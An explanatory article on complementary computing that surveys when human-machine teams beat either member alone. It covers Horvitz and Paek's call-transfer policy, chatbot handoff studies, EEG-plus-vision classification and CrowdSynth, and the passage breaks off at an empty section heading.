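# Complementary computing: when people and machines solve problems better together than either does alone

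## What it means for a person and a machine to do better together

Complementary computing combines human effort with automated reasoning under an explicit policy, which is a rule, usually a computed one, for when a person should help solve a problem and in what role. Horvitz and Paek (2007) defined the term in *Complementary computing*, a study at Microsoft of when an automated telephone system should transfer a caller to a human receptionist. Many automated services call in a person when they fail. For example, a call might go to the front desk after a speech recogniser mishears a name three times. Horvitz and Paek call this a back-off strategy. They wanted a broader policy that makes the best use of people and machines from the start, so that some callers might never encounter the automated system.

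Their term also covers more than mixed-initiative interaction, the usual name for dialogues in which a person and a program take turns to lead. It includes, for example, working out how many receptionists to employ, given how well the speech recogniser performs. In the telephone study, Horvitz and Paek could assume that a receptionist, once on the line, would give accurate help. They pointed out that this assumption might not last, since automation that starts out well below human experts has often come to match or surpass them. Once both the person and the machine make mistakes, and the machine perhaps makes fewer, it is no longer obvious what should count as doing better together.

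### Complementarity and augmentation

Call a person (or several people) and a machine a team when their outputs together yield one answer. The team achieves complementarity, which some papers call synergy, when it performs better than the person alone and better than the machine alone. It achieves augmentation when it performs better than the person alone, whether or not it beats the machine. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as

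L(team) < min{L(person), L(machine)},

where L is the loss, a measure of error over a set of cases with known answers.

A team can easily meet the weaker standard, doing better than the person alone, and miss the stronger one, doing better than either the person or the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 points, a large augmentation, but the AI alone was still more accurate. The same experimenters ran a test on bird photographs, with the same interface and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which is better than either alone.

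The standard that matters depends on whether the machine could do the job by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, either the person or the machine could do the job alone, so a team that does worse than the better of the two is hard to justify on accuracy.

Complementarity is a narrow achievement, though. It requires only that the team do better than either member alone, so two poor judges, right on 30% and 35% of cases, form a complementary team if together they reach 40%. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, once they know the true answers, so it offers no guidance to a doctor who is treating a patient. The condition also ignores the resources a team uses, so a gain of half a percentage point counts even if it doubles the time that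 each case takes.

Averaging over people can also mislead, as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains. Suppose an AI scores 80 alone, and two people score 60 and 90 alone. The weaker person copies the AI and gets 80, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 90. The average team score is 85, above both the AI's 80 and the average person's 75, so the population shows complementarity even though neither person did better with the AI than the better of the two would have done alone. The whole gain came from each person knowing whether to follow the AI.

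### How much there is to gain

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, and the person and the machine each get 80 right. What they could achieve as a team depends on which cases each gets wrong, not only on how many.

| Cases out of 100 | Errors coincide | Errors independent | Errors never overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
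| Only the person right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the machine right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| At least one right | 80 | 96 | 100 |

If a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 cases right and make their errors on the same cases, they always give the same answer, so no way of choosing between them gets more than 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so at least one is right on about 96. Choosing between their answers can then gain at most about 16 cases over either alone.

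Real pairs of judges mostly fall somewhere between these columns. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong as

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.5 makes both wrong on 12 cases and lowers the ceiling from 96 to 88. To measure such overlap from data one needs a baseline, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) takes it from independent judges: two of them at 80% would be right together or wrong together on 64 + 4 = 68 cases by chance, and only agreement beyond that is evidence that they share strengths and weaknesses.

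People gain less from working with a machine when it makes the same errors they do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), AI assistance brought smaller gains on book reviews than on the other tasks, and the AI's errors on book reviews were also much more strongly correlated with people's. Across the forecasting benchmarks in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models did not naturally have the pattern of errors that a gain requires, and prompts meant to make them err differently from people had limited effect.

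Two judges reach their ceiling only if the right one is picked every time they disagree. In the independent case, they disagree on 32 cases. Tossing a coin picks correctly on 16 of them, which brings the total to 64 + 16 = 80, the same as each judge alone. (With unequal judges, as Guo and colleagues show, the coin yields the average of the two accuracies, which is worse than using the better judge.) Picking correctly on 24 of the 32 would bring the total to 88, and all of that gain would come from knowing whom to believe on each case.

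The accuracy a person and a machine reach together can fall far below the share of cases that at least one of them gets right alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates human and AI errors in seven clinical datasets. In one, 12 radiologists read knee scans, saw the output of a simulated AI and then gave a final answer. The radiologists' first readings were right 76% of the time and the AI's 80%. Their errors were nearly independent, so at least one of the two was right on about 95% of readings, but the final answers were right on only 77%. The radiologists rarely gave up a correct answer, but they switched to the right answer in only 46 of the 284 readings where they had been wrong and the AI right.

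In another dataset, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool, and there was less room for improvement. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time and the tool 73%. At least one of the two was right 87% of the time, compared with the 94% expected if their errors had been independent. The endoscopists' final answers with the tool were right 80% of the time, which counts as complementarity because it is higher than either achieved alone.

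In 245 of roughly 10,600 readings in that study, the endoscopist's final answer was right although both first judgements had been wrong, and in 173 it was wrong although both had been right. Ferrario and colleagues allow the team's answer to differ from both members' answers, as it usually does with numerical estimates. If a person estimates 90, a machine estimates 110, and the truth is 100, the average is better than either estimate.

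### Meehl's broken leg and Licklider's symbiosis

Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula well before computers were common. In the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl compared trained clinicians with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as college grades and reoffending. The rules did about as well or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, according to the count reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Yet Meehl's best-known example favours the clinician. In the version retold in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will cut the prediction to nearly zero. Meehl accepted that such cases exist but insisted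 on counting how often clinicians are right when they think they have found one. Recht argues that this counting nearly decides the result, because a rule that fits past averages is very hard to beat when both sides have the same data and the score is an average. If so, a person's best chance of improving on the rule is to know something the data leave out, such as the broken leg.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and handle very improbable situations, while computers did the calculating, plotting and searching that took up most of a researcher's day. Licklider contrasted this with "semi-automatic" systems, which began as attempts at full automation and left people with the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider thought that machines might well outdo the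 human brain at most tasks eventually, but guessed that the partnership would be productive for about 15 years before then, though it could be 10 or 500.

### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

One arrangement divides the cases, so that either the person or the machine answers each one. In a handoff, the case changes hands partway through, as when an automated telephone system transfers a caller to a person. In deferral, a model decides for each case whether to leave the answer to a person. Dividing the cases saves human time, but the policy must predict who will do better, often before the person has looked at the case.

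Merging combines a human judgement and a machine judgement on the same case into one answer. It takes more human effort, because the person has to judge every merged case, but a formula can then use disagreement between the two judgements as evidence.

In an advised decision, a person sees the machine's output before making the final decision. The knee and colorectal studies both worked this way, as did part of a study from decades earlier in Meehl's book. In that study, a researcher called Melton had 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students. The results look a lot like augmentation without complementarity. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the poor forecasters did as well as the good ones once they could consult the formula's table. But counsellors who knew the formula's forecast tended to do worse than the formula itself, though this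 result was of borderline significance.

When a machine advises and a person decides, no computed policy settles their disagreements. The person has to decide whether to follow the machine, and can go wrong by following it when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance), as the radiologists did with most of the AI's useful corrections. Researchers have mostly tested this arrangement, although it differs from what Horvitz and Paek had in mind. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered left the final decision to a person, and only 3 of their 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance.

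### What a computed policy needs

A policy that divides or merges cases depends on estimates of how likely each party is to be right. If a machine states probabilities, it is important that they be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone is not quite enough, however. For example, two machines might each be right on 80 of 100 cases. The first attaches 80% confidence to every answer, while the second attaches 95% to half of its answers and 65% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second machine's confidence helps a policy decide which cases to send to a person. If its 50 less confident cases go to a person who is right 80% of the time on any kind of case, the team gets an average of 87.5 cases right, 47.5 from the machine and 40 from the person.

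People often give an answer without a probability. A policy can then use a confusion matrix, a table of how often a judge gives each label for each true class. A radiologist might report a tumour in 90 of 100 patients who have one and in 20 of 100 who do not. This radiologist is 4.5 times as likely to report a tumour in a patient who has one as in a patient who does not, and 8 times as likely to report no tumour in a patient without one as in a patient with one. The negative report therefore deserves more weight than the positive one, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

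Choosing between actions requires knowing how good or bad each possible outcome would be, as well as how likely it is. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz and Paek first measure utility in time, where less is better. If a caller who stays with the machine has a 70% chance of finishing in 20 seconds and a 30% chance of needing 90 seconds, the expected time is 14 + 27 = 41 seconds, so a receptionist who can finish the call in 30 seconds is the better choice.

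The same arithmetic can show whether to consult a person at all. The value of information is the expected gain in utility from obtaining one more piece of evidence, such as a human label, minus its cost. Suppose a machine's answer has an 80% chance of being right and a mistake costs $10, so the expected loss from acting on the answer is $2. A label from a person who is always right removes that loss, so if the label costs 50 cents, its value is $1.50. If the machine's answer has a 99% chance of being right, the expected loss is only 10 cents, and the label costs more than it could save. A fallible person's label is worth less, and there is no reason to ask for one if no answer would change the decision.

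## When to pass a caller from a machine to a person (1999–2007)

Eight years before he co-wrote the telephone study, Horvitz (1999) considered a simpler decision, whether a program should step in while someone is reading email. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists twelve principles for software that shares a task with its user. Several deal with uncertainty. It is often unclear what the user wants, so the program should act only when acting is expected to do more good than harm, ask when a question is worth the interruption, and make a wrong guess easy to dismiss.

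The test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Its initial training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then waited, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment. The expected utility of acting is

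p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

and the expected utility of waiting has the same form. Acting beats waiting once p exceeds

p* = h / (h + b),

where h is the harm of acting, compared with waiting, when the user wants nothing, and b is the benefit of acting when the user does want help.

Suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not. Waiting is worth 1 if the user wanted nothing and 0.4 if the user wanted help. Then h = 1, b = 0.6 and p* = 0.625. If LookOut can also ask, and asking is worth 0.8 in either case, it should wait when p is below about 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.8, and act when p is higher.

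These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, which raises p*, and failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read them first.

LookOut's user was always at hand, so answering a question took only a moment's attention. But a receptionist serves many callers, so the wait for help changes from minute to minute with the length of the queue.

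### VoiceDialer and its logs

VoiceDialer handled internal directory calls at Microsoft. The caller spoke a name, and the system tried to match it to one of more than 20,000 entries in the company's address book. It followed a fixed script of at most four steps, and in each step the caller said something and the system analyzed it. Horvitz and Paek obtained logs of about 60,000 sessions, covering roughly a year.

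| How the session ended | Share |
| --- | --- |
| VoiceDialer recognised the name and connected the call | 45% |
| The caller pressed a key to get an operator | 25% |
| The caller hung up | 13% |
| VoiceDialer reached its limit of mistakes and passed the call to an operator | 12% |
| VoiceDialer inferred that the name was not in the directory and passed the call to an operator | 6% |

So 38% of callers hung up or asked for a person. Among the rest, these shares imply a success rate of 45 in 63, or 71%, though Horvitz and Paek give 66%.

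Experts had tuned the recogniser by hand to the pronunciation of employees' names, so without maintenance its accuracy fell as people left and new ones arrived. A fixed rule, such as transferring a caller after a set number of mistakes, would not adjust to this decline. A policy retrained on recent logs would transfer callers earlier as the recogniser got worse, and later again once someone had fixed it.

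### Predicting how a call will end

At each step of a call, the policy needs to forecast how the session will end and how long it will take if it ends that way. Horvitz and Paek learned models for both forecasts from the logs, using Bayesian networks, which represent variables as points in a graph and the probabilistic dependencies between them as arrows. A search procedure tried many graphs and scored each by how well it accounted for the data. For each of the four steps, they built two outcome models, one for all calls and one that left out callers who hung up, and a duration model for each of the five outcomes.

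The models' inputs included what the caller and the system had done so far, and the list of candidate names that the recogniser produced after each utterance. The most useful clues were sometimes indirect, such as how confidence scores were distributed across the list and whether the same name kept appearing in successive lists.

To test the models, Horvitz and Paek split the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome. "Engaged" callers are those who did not hang up.

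| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all calls | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy, engaged callers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The dip at the third step is less serious than it looks, since the baseline also falls, from about 0.69 at the first step to 0.50 at the third, probably because many of the easy calls have ended by then. At the first step, duration forecasts were off by an average of about 4 seconds for calls that would succeed and about 10 seconds for calls that would reach the limit of mistakes.

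Two details make these accuracies harder to interpret. The baseline of 0.69 at the first step is far above the 45% share of the most common outcome in the full log, so the models seem to have used a different mix of sessions. Also, one group of inputs summarised the session "once it has finished", including its total length, which a live system could not know. However, Horvitz and Paek also write that the models at each step used observations from that step and earlier ones. If any end-of-session summaries were included, the accuracies are too high.

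### The transfer rule

Horvitz and Paek began with the caller's time as the only cost. Let w be the time an operator needs now, counting both the queue and the help itself, and t the time the caller has already spent. In the simplest case, with one kind of success and one kind of failure, the expected total time for a caller who stays with the machine is

E = pS + (1 − p)(F + w),

where p is the probability of success, S the mean length of a successful session, and F the mean time before a failing session goes to an operator. The last w is there because a caller whom the machine fails must join the queue anyway. The policy transfers the caller when the expected remaining time is longer than the time an operator needs:

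E − t > w.

(One sentence in the paper reverses this and has the system transfer callers when the operator would take longer. The inequality, and the account of the simulations, have it the right way round.)

A caller who has spent 10 seconds with the machine might have a 0.6 probability of success, with a mean total time of 30 seconds, and a 0.4 probability of failing after a total of 60 seconds and then going to the operator. If a transfer takes w seconds, the expected total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (60 + w) = 42 + 0.4w seconds. Ten of those seconds have already passed, so staying with the machine takes another 32 + 0.4w on average, while transferring now takes w. The caller should therefore go to an operator if w is below 32/0.6, or about 53 seconds.

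In general, the cut-off is the expected remaining time with the machine divided by the probability of success. Suppose the recogniser fails again, and at 20 seconds the chance of success has fallen to 0.3. The mean total time with the machine is now 40 seconds if it succeeds and still 60 if it fails. The expected remaining machine time is 34 seconds, hardly more than before, but the cut-off is now 34/0.3, or about 113 seconds. The caller will probably have to queue eventually, so even a long queue is worth joining now.

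The system repeats the comparison as the call goes on, but each time it considers only two plans: transfer now, or let the old script run to its end. Horvitz and Paek call this a greedy approximation. With an operator time of 50 seconds, the first caller above faces 52 seconds by staying and 50 by transferring, so the system transfers the call. But suppose the caller's next reply, 5 seconds away, will show whether the machine will succeed. If it will, the caller finishes 20 seconds from now. If not, the system can transfer the caller then, for a total of 55 seconds. The expected time is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 55 = 34 seconds, which is 16 seconds less than transferring now. That saving is the value of the information in one more reply. As long as the forecasts are right and the queue is steady, the greedy rule can err only by transferring callers too soon, because it ignores the chance to transfer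 later and so overestimates the time needed if the caller stays.

### Replaying the calls

Horvitz and Paek tested the policy by replaying logged calls they had not used for training. At each step, a simulator ran the forecasts on what VoiceDialer had observed by then and recorded whether the policy would have transferred the caller. They assumed a value for the operator's time and varied it from zero to 120 seconds.

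Horvitz and Paek first looked at callers who had pressed a key to get an operator, and counted how many the policy would have transferred sooner. With no wait for an operator, it would have transferred all of them. As the wait grew, the share fell along an S-shaped curve, because it became more worthwhile to risk staying with the machine. They ran this analysis with the most accurate of their ten outcome models, on 257 sessions, and the least accurate, on 303. The average savings were similar, but when waits were long, savings varied more from call to call with the less accurate model.

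The second analysis covered all callers who reached an operator by any route, more than 2,100 sessions for each model. Early transfers declined less steeply as waits grew, and the average time saved was larger but more variable. In a third analysis, Horvitz and Paek let the policy intervene at each of the four steps, with waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds. Sessions were shorter on average and varied less in length than under the old script.

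The first two analyses are biased in the policy's favor because they include only callers who needed an operator in the end, for whom an earlier transfer is usually a gain if the queue is short. They leave out the callers whom VoiceDialer went on to connect, some of whom the policy would have sent to a queue unnecessarily. The replay method is sounder than it might seem, because the log records what happened to each caller who stayed with the machine, and only the outcome of an early transfer is hypothetical.

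### Queues, frustration and lost callers

A policy that transfers many callers changes the queue, even though a single transfer hardly affects it. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined forecasts of whether a call would fail with queueing models, which relate waiting times to the volume of calls and the time each one takes. They checked the result against logged calls.

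A textbook queue shows why this matters. Suppose one operator handles two calls a minute on average, and calls arrive at random. If they arrive at a rate of one a minute, the mean time from joining the queue to finishing is 1/(2 − 1) = 1 minute. If a new policy raises the rate by half, to 1.5 a minute, the mean time doubles to 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2 minutes.

The 2007 policy uses the current wait at the call centre, so it partly corrects for congestion by transferring fewer people when the queue grows. But it doesn't account for the delay that each transferred caller causes for those behind. Horvitz and Paek suggested adding a term for how much each transfer lengthens the wait, and using queueing simulations to decide how many operators to employ.

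They also set out a more detailed measure of cost, in dollars. It has separate cost functions for time spent talking to the machine and time spent waiting in a queue. The cost of time with the machine can rise with the number of recognition errors, to reflect frustration. The measure also includes the costs of running the automated system, having an operator handle the call, and losing a caller who hangs up. The expected cost of staying with the machine covers four outcomes: the machine succeeds, the caller reaches an operator, the caller joins the queue and gives up, or the caller hangs up on the machine. The policy compares this total with the expected cost of an immediate transfer, which includes the chance that the caller gives up in the queue.

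For the caller with a 50-second operator time, the time-only rule favors transferring by 2 seconds. But if the caller's time costs 1 cent a second and an operator's handling of a call costs 40 cents, staying costs 52 cents of time plus a 40% chance of the operator's fee, or 68 cents in all, while transferring costs 90, so the caller should stay. If frustration doubles the cost of each second with the machine, staying costs 100 cents (64 for machine time, 20 for expected operator time and 16 for the expected fee), and the caller should be transferred.

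Horvitz and Paek did not run this version. It would have needed data on how long people wait in a queue before giving up, and studies of what callers would pay to avoid a conversation full of mistakes.

### What the study shows about complementarity

Horvitz and Paek assumed that operators always give accurate help. Adding the machine therefore cannot improve on the operator's accuracy, so the team cannot achieve complementarity by that measure.

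Transferring only some callers to an operator can take less time on average than transferring all of them or none. Suppose half of callers would need another 20 seconds if they stayed with the machine, and the other half would need 80, including any later wait for an operator. Transferring a caller now takes 50 seconds, because the operator handles the easy calls no better than the machine and takes longer to reach. The average is then 50 seconds whether everyone is transferred or everyone stays with the machine. A policy that can tell the two groups apart transfers only the second group, which lowers the average to 35 seconds.

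This kind of gain depends on operators being scarce. When there is no wait for an operator, the policy transfers every caller and the machine contributes nothing. A proper test would therefore compare the policy with a call centre where people answer every call, including the queues that would result. Horvitz and Paek instead compared it with the old script, which also combined machine and operator but used a cruder rule for transferring calls. Their simulations are good evidence that a computed rule can save time compared with a fixed one, but they did not test the policy on live callers.

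### Do customers want the fastest route?

Later experiments give reason to doubt that time alone is the right measure. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) had people choose between two ways of getting a request resolved. One involved a wait followed by certain success, as with a live agent. The other began at once but had a known chance of failing, in which case participants had to wait for a second stage, as with a chatbot backed by a person. Participants actually waited, and received a fixed payment once the request was resolved.

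Participants chose the second route less often than they would have if they had simply minimised their expected time. This happened even when nothing on the screen mentioned people or bots, so much of the reluctance was about the process. Kagan and colleagues attribute it to a dislike of uncertain waits and of being passed from one stage to another. Labelling the second route as a chatbot increased the reluctance only when the waits were long. Telling people the average total time on each route made them more willing to try the bot.

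A transfer policy that minimises expected time would therefore keep some callers with the machine even though they would rather spend a few extra seconds to reach a person. However, people in these experiments chose at the start, and callers halfway through a conversation may feel differently.

Kagan and colleagues also surveyed 400 people about recent customer service. Respondents recalled that live agents had resolved between 79% and 87% of requests, and chatbots between 34% and 42%. The assumption that the person always succeeds is much safer for a receptionist looking up a name than for an agent sorting out a refund.

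### Handing over chatbot conversations

Much later work on chatbots treats handoff as a classification problem. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to label each message in a conversation as "normal" or "transferable". They collected 7,500 sales conversations from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The network used signs that a conversation was going badly, such as repeated questions, difficult wording and negative emotion. Its inputs did not include the current wait for an operator.

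Liu and colleagues instead include the trade-off between customers' patience and operators' time in the way they score the network. Ordinary measures count a handoff one message early as a mistake. Theirs gives it partial credit, from 0.61 to 0.95, depending on the tolerance allowed. Another setting penalises late handoffs more than early ones, or the reverse. Whoever evaluates the system fixes that setting in advance, whereas in the 2007 rule the balance shifts with the queue.

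Some more recent customer-service systems also rely on triggers and rules. According to *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, escalates by default when a customer clearly asks for a human or shows strong frustration, and firms can add their own rules. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, reports that a purpose-built model makes Fin's escalation decisions with more than 98% accuracy. That figure measures whether the model escalates when it should, not whether customers get an answer sooner. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which a language model's signals can suggest a handoff, but counters and fixed rules determine whether it happens. The system's operator sets the thresholds by hand.

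The best evidence on what happens after a handoff comes from a field experiment at Alibaba in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats from 647 customer-service workers. Of these workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard requests. They took over when an algorithm flagged trouble or when they saw fit. The other workers handled every chat themselves. The table compares 11,069 chats that the AI began with similar chats that people handled throughout. Ratings are on a five-point scale, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

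| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm found a request beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | no clear change |

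Customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the AI finished alone, even though these were by far the quickest and customers came back no more often than after talking to a person. Judged only on time, these chats would have looked very successful.

The 2007 study also assumes that a person gives the same help whenever the call arrives, but the frustrated customers cast doubt on this. The algorithm tended to flag frustration late in the chat. Workers who took over then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than in other handoffs. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as already lost. The researchers could not randomise which customers became angry, however, and some of the difference may come from harder problems that their matching missed. If a late handoff does make the person less effective, the transfer rule should account for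 that as well as the lost time.

Work on policies that account for the queue has continued mainly in operations research. In *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), each task sent to a person has a fixed processing cost, plus a congestion cost that rises ever more steeply with the number of tasks waiting. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) uses dynamic programming, which plans over future steps, to decide how long a live agent should work with a customer before passing the case to a human expert. Horvitz and Paek left out this kind of planning.

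Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, drop the assumption that the firm already has good forecasts. In their model, every request goes to a chatbot first, and the policy learns the success rates while choosing how much to spend on each attempt and which queue the human agent should serve. They prove that its total extra cost, compared with a policy that knew those rates from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the extra cost per request shrinks towards zero. They tested the policy on synthetic data. It can in effect skip the chatbot by spending nothing on it, but unlike the VoiceDialer policy, it cannot interrupt an attempt.

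The greedy comparison itself has reappeared among AI agents. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent working through a task can pass it to a more capable senior one. Under the simplest rule, it does so when its estimated chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the senior agent's chance of success, γ the cost of escalating, L the loss from a wrong answer, κ the cost of each further step and T − t the number of steps left. Like the 2007 rule, this compares an immediate handoff with finishing the job locally, but it measures errors as well as effort, and it allows for a fallible expert. If escalating costs a tenth as much as a mistake and no steps remain, a junior agent should call on a perfect senior whenever its own chance of success is below 90%. If the senior is right only 80% of the time, the threshold drops to 70%.

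## Combining human input with machine vision (2008–2012)

A year after the telephone study, some of Horvitz and Paek's colleagues at Microsoft Research tried using brain signals, a much weaker kind of human input than an operator's help. *Combining Brain Computer Interfaces with Vision for Object Categorization* (Kapoor, Shenoy and Tan, 2008) combined a computer vision algorithm that sorts pictures with brain signals from people who were not trying to sort them. *Complementary Computing for Visual Tasks* (Kapoor, Tan and colleagues, including Horvitz, 2008) reviewed that work and then used the signals to train the vision algorithm itself. In 2012 Horvitz returned to explicit policies, with a system that decides how many volunteers should look at a picture of a galaxy.

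### Reading pictures from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Fourteen people wore caps with 32 electrodes while pictures of faces, animals and inanimate objects flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds each, about half a second apart. They had to count the pictures containing butterflies, which kept their attention on the screen. Nobody told them that the researchers wanted to classify the pictures.

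Different kinds of picture produce different EEG signals. A face, for example, usually causes a sharp dip in some channels about 170 milliseconds after it appears. From a single viewing, a classifier that used only EEG labelled 55.3% of pictures correctly on average, compared with a third for guessing. With up to ten viewings, it reached 73.5%. Faces were the easiest category. A single viewing was enough to tell faces from objects 75.3% of the time, but animals from objects only 65.0%.

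To add the vision algorithm, Kapoor and colleagues used kernels. A kernel can be written as a table of how similar each picture is to every other picture. The vision kernel compared small patches of the pictures and gave close matches more weight than loose ones. Each person's EEG supplied another kernel, in which two pictures counted as similar if they had produced similar brain signals. The combined kernel was a weighted sum:

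K = α₀K(vision) + α₁K(person 1) + … + α₁₄K(person 14).

In an ideal table, two pictures would have a similarity of 1 if they were from the same category and 0 if they were not. Kapoor and colleagues chose the non-negative weights that minimized the sum of squared differences between K and this ideal table on the training pictures. A standard classifier then used K as its input.

Adding kernels helps when the sources miss different similarities. Suppose the pictures in each of two pairs belong to the same category, and those in a third pair do not. The vision similarities for the three pairs are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the EEG similarities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. With either source alone, one matching pair scores only 0.1 higher than the mismatched pair. The best weights are about 0.79 each, which gives combined similarities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.32.

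Kapoor and colleagues trained the classifiers on 180 pictures and tested them on 60 others.

| Evidence | Right out of 60 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EEG from all 14 people, one viewing | 41 | 68.33% |
| Vision alone | 49 | 81.67% |
| Vision and EEG, one viewing | 52 | 86.67% |
| Vision and EEG, vote over ten viewings | 55 | 91.67% |

With one viewing, the combination classified only three more pictures correctly than vision alone. But the gain is probably real, because the combination beat both EEG alone and vision alone in nine of the ten rounds of viewing, and on average over 100 random splits of the 180 training pictures. The two sources also made different mistakes. The EEG classifier mistook chimpanzees for faces, for example, while the vision algorithm did slightly worse than EEG on animals, perhaps because animal pictures often have other objects in the background.

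The combination did better than either the vision algorithm or the EEG classifier, but this is not complementarity between a person and a machine, because anyone asked whether a picture showed a face, an animal or an object would presumably have been right nearly every time. The argument for EEG was that it might save effort, because typing labels is slow, whereas the brain produces an informative signal even when a picture is on the screen for only 40 milliseconds. LIINC's *brain computer interfaces* describes a Columbia University system with a similar purpose, which combines real-time EEG with computer vision to sort images for professional analysts.

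In a third experiment, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether brain signals could be an easy source of labels for training a vision system that later works without people. They gave the system ten labelled pictures per category. For further pictures, they used soft labels derived from the EEG, which are estimates with a stated uncertainty. The training treated this uncertainty as extra noise, so a very uncertain EEG label had almost no effect. For example, a hand-made label with a noise variance of 0.1 counts ten times as much as an EEG label of the same picture with a variance of 1.

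At test time the system had only the pictures. Its accuracy rose by one or two percentage points from a little over 60%, and using more than seven people brought no further gain. In the second experiment, a different vision classifier with 60 real labels per category had reached almost 82% on the test pictures. The soft labels carried some information, but they were a poor substitute for asking someone what the pictures showed.

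### CrowdSynth and Galaxy Zoo

Kapoor and colleagues hoped eventually to use value of information to choose between kinds of human effort. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, built such a system, CrowdSynth, for volunteers' votes. They tested it on data from Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project in which volunteers label images from an astronomical survey with one of six answers, such as elliptical galaxy, clockwise spiral or merger. By then the project had collected more than 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies.

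CrowdSynth uses two models learned from past votes. An answer model estimates the probability of each possible final classification, and a vote model predicts the next volunteer's vote. Both use 453 features that software extracted from each image, the votes so far, and facts about the volunteers who cast them, such as how long they usually spend on a galaxy and how often they have been right.

Kamar and colleagues tried several ways of building the answer model. One began with an estimate from the image and updated it by Bayes' rule after each vote, which worked best when there were few votes. A direct model, which predicts the answer from all the evidence at once, did better when there were many, and reached 95% accuracy at 45 votes. They used the direct model in CrowdSynth. The next vote is harder to predict than the answer. Even after 15 votes, the vote model was right only about 65%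 of the time.

Experts had not classified hundreds of thousands of galaxies, so Kamar and colleagues took the volunteers' consensus as the truth. If at least 80% of the votes on a galaxy agreed, the majority classification was the correct answer. Otherwise the correct answer was "undecidable". This category helps a planner avoid collecting 50 votes on a galaxy when the volunteers are never going to agree.

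### Why a short lookahead fails

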